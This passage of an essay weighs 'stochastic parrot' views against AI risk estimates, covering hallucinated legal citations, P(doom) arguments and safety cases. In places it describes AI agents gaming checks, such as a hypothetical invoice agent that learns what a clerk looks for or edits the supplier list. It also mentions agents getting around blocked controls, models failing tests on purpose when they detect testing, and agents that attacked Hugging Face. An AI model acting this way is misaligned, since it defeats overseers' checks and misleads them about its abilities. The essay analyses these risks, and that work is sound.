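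A New York case shows how heavily people can rely on AI. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a defence lawyer who cited 60 cases in a brief, 14 of which did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, as did a brief he proposed later.

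If each of the three reviews had independently caught 80% of the invented cases (an assumed figure), only 0.2³, or 0.8%, would have got through. The final brief still contained 14, so the reviews either caught very little or tended to miss the same cases.

The parrot view predicts invented citations well, since they have the right form but refer to nothing. But a model that understood the law and had learned to guess when it didn't know would also invent citations, so these cases are better evidence that the harm occurs than that the view is correct. They also don't show that fluent wording kept lawyers from checking, because a lawyer in a hurry might not check clumsy text either. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong answers in fluent and clumsy wording and comparing how often they check.

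More accurate models may not remove the danger if people respond by checking less. The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

error rate × (1 − share of errors that people catch)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors. Then 2% of its answers are unnoticed errors. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time but its users catch 20% of the errors, the figure rises to 4%.

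### Who pays for the mistake

Court filings are a hard test for the claim about accountability, because somebody has to sign them and judges do punish the people who sign. The New York judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. In the American cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. New cases still appear, so holding a person accountable has not been enough to prevent the harm.

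Bender's encyclopedia article describes a related problem, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame and protects the organisation that built it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The court records fit this description, because in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database doesn't identify the AI tool, which makes it hard to hold the tool's maker responsible.

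The harm also falls heavily on people without lawyers, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases. Some of them presumably used a chatbot because they couldn't afford legal help. This fits the concern in the 2021 paper about who is harmed, although the counts don't show whether these people are more likely to make such errors or just use chatbots more.

### Catastrophe as advertising

Many critics who expect these harms think warnings of catastrophe make the harms worse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the parrot paper, whose authors soon objected. Margaret Mitchell, one of them, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", as quoted in Reuters'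 *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

In a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, the authors accuse the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and list present harms that it left out, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power. They argue that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the software can do, which leads people to trust it too much. They also object that such talk treats the software as the one acting, when its builders are responsible.

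Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed this criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In her encyclopedia article, Bender describes the "con" as working on several levels. Text that seems to come from a mind impresses people, and companies then label unrelated technologies "AI" so that the chatbot's apparent intelligence makes those products more credible. When El Español asked Bender in November 2026 whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes, because they leave people thinking that the companies have a super-technology and that it is best to buy it soon.

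The critics are right that the warning and the sales pitch both assume that extremely capable AI is close. That is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but it doesn't make the assumption false, just as a drug can be strong even though its maker profits from saying so. Independent evidence has to settle the question, and the hidden games and computer-checked proofs described earlier are better evidence than either side's motives. Commercial motives also don't explain some warnings well, such as the cybersecurity rating that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra.

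The point about responsibility holds even if the systems are as capable as the companies claim. OpenAI is responsible for running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whether or not the agents were pursuing a goal.

### Does it distract from present harms?

Critics also charge that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this out as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that the warnings have four effects, and the second is that these effects distract from present harms. They examine whether each effect occurs, whether the warnings cause it and whether it would distract anyone.

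| Claimed effect of the warnings | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They increase hype and investment. | Investment in generative AI did soar, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. |
| They let technology executives dominate policy. | Executives had that influence already, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play risks down. |
| They let companies turn discussion towards the future. | There is little evidence of this. Google, for example, publicly withdrew an image generator over biased pictures. |
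| They lead politicians to legislate for future systems. | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cite Grunewald (2023), who found that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose, and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

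They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to focus on cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves little.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the institute that published the pause letter, though readers can check the examples for themselves. A more serious limitation is that the examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much more they would have got without the warnings. The examples are enough to reject the claim that one concern has crowded out the other, but the warnings may still have reduced attention to present harms to a lesser degree.

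The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders mostly side with those who emphasise present harms, and they share the worry about distraction. But they write in *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security, that a civilisation should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

### Expecting harm without the parrot

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt predictions of AI catastrophe without calling models parrots. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI could transform society, but they expect this to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

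Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power, and they think societies can manage these with familiar tools. They prefer to put many defences outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for advertising or fraud, but an email filter can examine the sender and the links. They would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few companies, because they fear that restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed if a safeguard failed.

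Their position fits rising test scores more easily than the parrot view does, because they expect progress in the laboratory to outpace its effects on the world. But it depends on adoption staying slow where mistakes would do serious harm, so it is much less reassuring if people quickly hand over important decisions to AI.

### Unreliable systems with authority

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender objects that these decisions require judgment, so officials elected to make them are avoiding their duty by handing them to a chatbot. She argues that the chatbot's choices will be random at best and will more likely reproduce old biases.

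In a Mississippi case, the faulty text had legal force. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge issued a temporary order against a state law restricting what schools may teach about diversity. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, misquoted the law and attributed statements to people who weren't real. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 an appeals court disagreed, cancelled a later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

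People worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms can both object to these arrangements, since each arrangement gives a system power that nobody has shown it can use properly. The two groups also agree on some remedies. The parrot paper's authors supported the pause letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, and they want companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Outsiders would need much the same disclosure to check the data for dangerous knowledge.

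An agent that can work around a check calls for different remedies than one that only makes random errors. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. If the agent sometimes invents a supplier, a clerk who compares each payment with a list of real suppliers will catch most of the mistakes. But an agent that is trying to get payments approved may learn what the clerk looks for or add the false supplier to the list. The company therefore has to keep the list where the agent can't change it, which someone who expected only random errors might not think to do.

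## How much weight the views should carry in a risk assessment

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices has to choose safeguards before anyone has settled what language models are. Planning only for random errors saves money if the agent makes no other kind, but the managers also need to consider how likely that assumption is to be wrong and how much the company would lose if it is.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

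In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to include in a risk estimate the possibility that the argument behind it is flawed. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any argument that a risk is very small.

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't, the full probability is

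P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and retraction catches only the more obvious flaws. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out a reaction involving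 lithium-7.

The formula matters most when someone argues that a language model can't do some dangerous thing. That argument sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) can still be well above zero because the argument may be wrong.

Ord and colleagues look for errors in the background theory, in its application to the case and in the calculations. For the parrot view, the theory might be that a language model learns only surface statistics. Applying it means assuming that some dangerous task needs more than surface statistics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 80% sure of the theory, 70% sure of the application if the theory is right, and 95% sure that nobody has made a mistake in the calculations. Their confidence in the whole argument should be

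0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.53

Applying these views to risk means turning a claim about what language models are into a claim about what they cannot do. People who are confident that models understand nothing often skip this step.

### A worked example

The same reasoning works with more than two possibilities. If the hypotheses H exclude each other and cover every case, then

P(harm) = sum of P(H) × P(harm | H)

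Suppose a bank wants to know the probability that its AI agents will cause a $1 billion loss over the next five years. It considers three hypotheses. The strong deflationary hypothesis is that the agents can only retrieve and recombine text. The mixed hypothesis is that they also learn some general rules but become unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. The non-deflationary hypothesis is that their abilities extend well to unfamiliar tasks and that they can pursue goals nobody gave them.

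The bank then runs a test in which an agent finds a new way around a blocked control. The bank had estimated the probability of this result as 0.05 under the strong hypothesis, 0.5 under the mixed one and 0.8 under the non-deflationary one. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Credence before the test | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the risk | Credence after the test | Contribution after the test |
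|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong deflationary | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.07 | 0.01% |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.45 | 0.45% |
| Non-deflationary | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.00% | 0.48 | 2.39% |
| Total | 1 | | 1.35% | 1 | about 2.8% |

Before the test, the bank thinks the strong deflationary hypothesis is the most likely of the three, but that hypothesis contributes less than 4% of the total risk. About three quarters of the risk comes from the hypothesis the bank thinks is least likely. If the bank used only the figure for the most likely hypothesis, it would estimate the risk at 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of more than 13.

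To get the new credences, the bank multiplies each old credence by the likelihood of the result and divides by the sum of the products, which is 0.335. The result roughly doubles the bank's estimate of the risk, even though the bank hasn't changed its view of how dangerous any of the three kinds of agent would be.

### When the strong view would dominate

A high enough credence would make the strong view decisive. Suppose the bank gives it a credence of c and splits the rest between the other two hypotheses in the same proportion as before. The total risk is then

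0.001 × c + 0.026 × (1 − c)

The strong hypothesis contributes more than half of the total only when c is above about 96%. A bank that was 99% sure of the hypothesis would put the total at about 0.13%, close to the figure the hypothesis gives alone. So only someone who is nearly certain of the strong view can justify ignoring the others.

The credences also matter less if the probability of harm is similar under each hypothesis. Some people think even very capable agents would be safe, because their developers would control them. If the bank agreed and put the probability of harm at 0.2% under both of the other hypotheses, the total would be 0.15%, and the dispute over the stochastic-parrot view would hardly affect it. The bank would then be relying on its developers' controls, which it could check.

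Deflationary views can also raise a risk estimate, such as the probability that an agent will pay at least one supplier that doesn't exist. An agent that only strings plausible text together seems more likely to do this than one that understands what a supplier is. With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three hypotheses and the original credences, the total is 23%, and about two thirds of it comes from the strong deflationary hypothesis. Managers who hold the stochastic-parrot view therefore have the most reason to employ a clerk to check the payments.

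### Invented numbers and missing hypotheses

An obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. The same objection applies to estimates of P(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), so each estimate depends on one person's judgment about matters such as timing and how hard AI will be to control.

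*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who had warned of disaster also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative opinions. They can't avoid relying on them by doing nothing, because that is also a choice with risks to weigh.

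That is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it doesn't make any particular number right. The bank's figures are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Lowering the probability of harm on the strong hypothesis from 0.001 to zero reduces the total only from 1.35% to 1.30%, while raising the probability on the non-deflationary hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the total to 2.35%. The bank should therefore spend most of its time on how a capable agent might cause a loss, and very little on whether a stochastic parrot could.

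The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, so no list of hypotheses from that time would have included it.

The bank can reserve some credence, say 5%, for possibilities it hasn't thought of. The total falls from 1.35% to 1.28% if those possibilities are harmless, but rises to 6.28% if they make a loss certain. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that extra uncertainty could in principle move an estimate either way, but an estimate already near zero has much more room to rise.

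### Evidence that overlaps

Several pieces of evidence may be worth little more than one. A forecasting tournament held in 2022 provides a real example. It asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of prediction, about four tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened:

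| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score that models reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The score that models reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The score that models reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

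Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster general progress in AI raises all of these scores, so the superforecasters may have made one mistake about the speed of AI rather than four separate ones. To combine the results properly, we would need the probability of all four happening together on each view. The ratio of those two probabilities could favour the experts by much less than 65 to 1.

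Agreement between sources can mislead in the same way. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments, which is what a supporter of the parrot view would expect.

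The same problem affects the four reassuring inferences about language models. All four share the premise that models mostly reproduce human writing, and if it is false, they all lose their main support. They are therefore not four independent layers of protection. If a model can discover something dangerous, the inference that it won't pursue a goal may fail too.

The physicists who defended the safety of the Large Hadron Collider used arguments that depended less on each other. They first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it should still keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by natural cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If black holes were stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars would limit how fast one could grow. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail. Someone arguing that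 language models are safe could build a similar case by adding arguments that hold even if the models reason well, such as limits on what their agents can access.

### Tiny probabilities and needless caution

If a small chance of a vast harm is enough to justify action, almost anyone can demand action by describing a big enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those estimates deserve some trust, and the people who make them could be badly wrong.

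Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Asking for a plausible mechanism is also a useful test for claims about AI. A person who fears that agents will cause a disaster should be able to describe how, and an attack by an agent on a computer network is clearly a plausible way.

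Very small estimates also deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the collider's safety, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself, so it can't serve as the final figure for the risk.

The method can also require a lot of caution. Ord and colleagues supposed society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, out of a population of 6.5 billion. To stay within that limit, even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could justify so low a figure without further argument, and they asked for more analysis. A stricter reader might have kept the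 collider switched off, which would have prevented physicists from using it to find the Higgs boson.

An assessment therefore has to include what caution costs. Suppose a safeguard would halve the probability of the bank's $1 billion loss. On the original credences, it saves an expected

0.5 × 0.0135 × $1 billion = $6.75 million

Under the strong deflationary hypothesis alone, the safeguard saves only $0.5 million. A $2 million safeguard is therefore worth buying for a bank that considers all three hypotheses, but not for one that is certain of the strong hypothesis. A $10 million safeguard isn't worth buying in either case.

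Besides costing money, a safeguard can create risks. Narayanan and Kapoor fear, for example, that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power. The bank should estimate such harms under the same three hypotheses and subtract them from the safeguard's benefit, because a safeguard against clever agents does its harm even if the agents turn out to be stochastic parrots.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

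Someone who can't settle on a single credence can use a range. Suppose the bank's credence in the strong hypothesis could reasonably be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and the probability of harm if the non-deflationary hypothesis is true could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. With the other inputs unchanged, the total risk ranges from 0.28% to 6.05%.

The bank can still make some decisions with a range this wide. The safeguard that halves the risk now saves between $1.4 million and about $30 million. Whichever figures are right, the bank should buy it if it costs less than $1.4 million and reject it if it costs more than about $30 million.

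Between those prices, the bank could use another rule and choose the option with the smaller worst mistake. If it buys a $2 million safeguard and the risk is at the bottom of the range, it wastes $0.6 million. If it doesn't buy and the risk is at the top, it loses about $28 million in expected savings, so it should buy. With a $20 million safeguard, the worst mistakes are $18.6 million for buying and about $10 million for not buying, so it shouldn't buy. The rule doesn't always favour caution, but it depends heavily on the ends of the range. A bank that raises the top of the range to cover every fear will end up buying almost every safeguard.

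A robust option works reasonably well under every hypothesis. Keeping the supplier list where the agent can't edit it costs little and also prevents some accidental errors, so the bank can do it without first deciding what kind of agent it has. Retraining all staff to detect scheming agents would be much harder to justify to someone who thinks the non-deflationary hypothesis is unlikely.

### A plateau as a survival story

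Deflationary views have a definite place in some structured arguments about catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and they describe four main ways in which that could happen:

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, and nobody can build such systems.
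- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research.
- In the alignment story, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. P(doom) is therefore the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

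Parrot and lookup-table views support the technical plateau, since a system that can't get far beyond its training text should stop improving. But as Cappelen and colleagues define it, the plateau has to rule out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists, for a few thousand years. The parrot view is only about language models. Noah Smith, for example, thought chatbots were harmless but accepted that a later kind of AI might kill everyone.

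Cappelen and colleagues also argue against a plateau. AI systems might improve their own designs, with each improvement speeding up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems could become dangerous if people put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy. More computing power has also produced better models so far. They mention Gary Marcus's view that scaling can't produce the ability to plan, and the worry that developers will run out of human text, but they think such problems matter more over decades than over millennia.

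This last reply depends on the time frame. A barrier that lasts thirty years is a short delay if the question is the risk up to the year 5000, but it could largely determine the risk estimate for a government deciding what to do in the next five years. Deflationary views therefore deserve more weight in short-term estimates than Cappelen and colleagues give them, provided the evidence supports a barrier that is close.

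One of their examples shows how much a change of mind about the plateau would matter. An "alignment fan" gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above. The result is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

If a deflationary argument convinced this person that a technical plateau was 50% likely, their P(doom) would fall to 12%. They would have to be about 96% sure of the plateau to get P(doom) below 1% without changing the other figures.

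Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists need a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful still leaves a 20% chance that neither will. To keep P(doom) under 5%, they must also think that alignment or oversight would have more than a 75% chance of working in that case.

They also consider a pessimist who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%. The preprint puts the resulting P(doom) at between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. This doesn't affect their argument, but it is the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warn about.

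If a technical plateau is coming, Cappelen and colleagues think safety work should turn to less dramatic problems, such as systems that malfunction, misinformation and people becoming too dependent on machines. A plateau might not ensure humanity's survival, though. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a gradual accumulation of harms, in which AI weakens economic and political institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse doesn't require superintelligence, so a model that never gets much better could still contribute to it.

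### Why experts disagree

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert estimates of P(doom) ranging from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). Estimates also varied widely among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question that Kauk later put to models. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

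Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind such differences. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

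Thirty-seven percent of the experts accepted that AIs will have no goals of their own, a belief close to the inference that a text predictor won't pursue goals. The correlation suggests that such beliefs matter to how worried experts are, but it doesn't establish which comes first. Seeing AI as a tool might lead a person to dismiss the risk, or they might call it a tool because they already dismiss the risk.

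Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the tendency Russell described for capable systems to acquire resources and keep themselves running. Unfamiliarity may make people less worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The sample was also small, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship.

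Experts can have a low opinion of current methods and still be concerned about risk. Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the sample must therefore have agreed with the second statement but not the first.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' beliefs about long-term risk and their accuracy on the questions from its 2022 tournament that now have answers. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and these covered subjects besides AI, such as hydrogen prices. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The results are reasonable evidence that people underestimated AI, and that superforecasters did so more than experts, but they don't identify anyone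 whose figure for 2100 we should adopt.

### What developers measure

Developers don't have to settle this disagreement before they release a model. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and the company tests each model against them. The thresholds concern what a model can help someone do, so a model that crosses one gets the stronger safeguards whether or not it understands anything.

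If a model is below the thresholds, its developer can argue that it is safe enough to release because it can't do the dangerous thing. Deflationary views are supposed to provide this kind of claim about limits, but here the claim rests on tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that most early safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, will be arguments from inability like this one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

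An argument about cyberattacks might go like this:

1. The developer decides how serious an attack has to be to count as unacceptable.
2. It identifies an ability that any such attack would need, such as breaking into a defended network.
3. It chooses test tasks that a model with this ability could do.
4. It shows that the model fails these tasks even when skilled people try hard to get it to succeed.
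5. It concludes that the model can't carry out the attack.

Developers have to put most of their effort into defending the threshold and the tests. The tests have to accurately measure what the model can do in the laboratory, and the results have to hold outside it. Developers must also consider that someone may fine-tune the released model or give it better tools, and that it may then gain an ability it lacked when tested.

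When test results are unclear and the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence. This is sensible if the burden of the safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, and that releasing a model that has crossed it without the safeguards would do harm 50 times as large as their burden. The expected harm of going without them is then five times the burden, so the developer should apply them.

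A "cannot rule out" decision puts the burden of proof on the people who want weaker safeguards, but it is not a finding that the model is dangerous. Critics who call it hype and enthusiasts who treat it as proof of a breakthrough both mistake it for such a finding. When the tests of a particular model are unclear, a general claim about what language models are isn't enough to justify weakening its safeguards.

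Developers can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability once it crosses the threshold for that ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says they will then have to argue that people and safeguards will keep the ability from causing unacceptable harm. OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". The new argument is harder to make, and the harm could be greater if it is wrong.

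Developers also have a stake in the result. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build it into their assumptions, whether they are promoting a technology or protesting against it. They suggest that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another argues that the danger is real, and that the two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds.

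### When a model fails a test

A success proves that a model can do a task at least once, but a failure has many possible causes. The simplest is too few attempts. A model with a 14% chance of success on each independent attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore fairly weak evidence against a success rate of 10%, which would still be worrying if the task were breaking into a bank. To rule out a 1% rate as confidently as 20 failures rule out a 14% rate, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row.

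More attempts won't help if the testers use the model badly. Anyone who had tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden ARC games with only the Standard harness would have underestimated it. A larger budget can also help, as it did with the Erdős problems.

Small doubts also add up over many releases. If each of 20 arguments from inability is 95% likely to be sound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is unsound is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator who approves all 20 models on this basis should expect to approve one because of an unsound argument, though that wouldn't necessarily lead to a disaster.

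A model might also fail on purpose if it can tell that someone is testing it. On the strong deflationary view, a model has no aims to hide, so deliberate failure isn't a concern. But the view also implies that performance depends heavily on wording, so a model that fails a test might succeed if the prompt were closer to its training text. Testers who accept the view should therefore try many more phrasings before reporting that a model can't do something, while those who reject it should worry more about whether the model recognises the test.

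### What a theory adds to the tests

Tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, and a theory is most useful for the rest. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of tested requests, and 5% of the requests it will get in use are unlike anything in the tests. If g is its rate of serious mistakes on those, its overall rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × g

If the agent has learned general rules, g and the total may both be close to 0.1%. If it mostly retrieves answers to familiar requests, g could be 20% (an invented figure), which raises the total to about 1.1%. Both agents would get the same test results, but the second is about eleven times as likely to make a serious mistake in use.

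A person who takes the retrieval view should be less worried than other people about an AI agent inventing an attack, and more worried about it mishandling an unusual payment. Using the view only to lower risk estimates is inconsistent. The parrot metaphor can lead people to take too few precautions, as Kempt and Lavie fear, but only if they forget what it implies about reliability.

A theory can also guide the choice of tests. If models mostly retrieve, testers should search the training text for dangerous methods and check whether the model can recite them. If models can combine harmless facts into dangerous ones, testers also need tasks whose answers don't appear in the text. With limited time, they could divide their effort roughly by how much risk each hypothesis contributes rather than by which one they believe.

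A theory should get more weight only if it predicts things that people can check before a disaster. If a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents, Ord and colleagues recommend comparing it with those. The company with the invoice agent could do this using its own payment records. If the agent only makes random errors, the clerk should catch about as many false payments as in trials, and those the clerk misses should be similar to those the clerk stops. If false payments start to cluster just below the amount at which the clerk looks closely, the managers should become less confident that the errors are random and move the supplier list.
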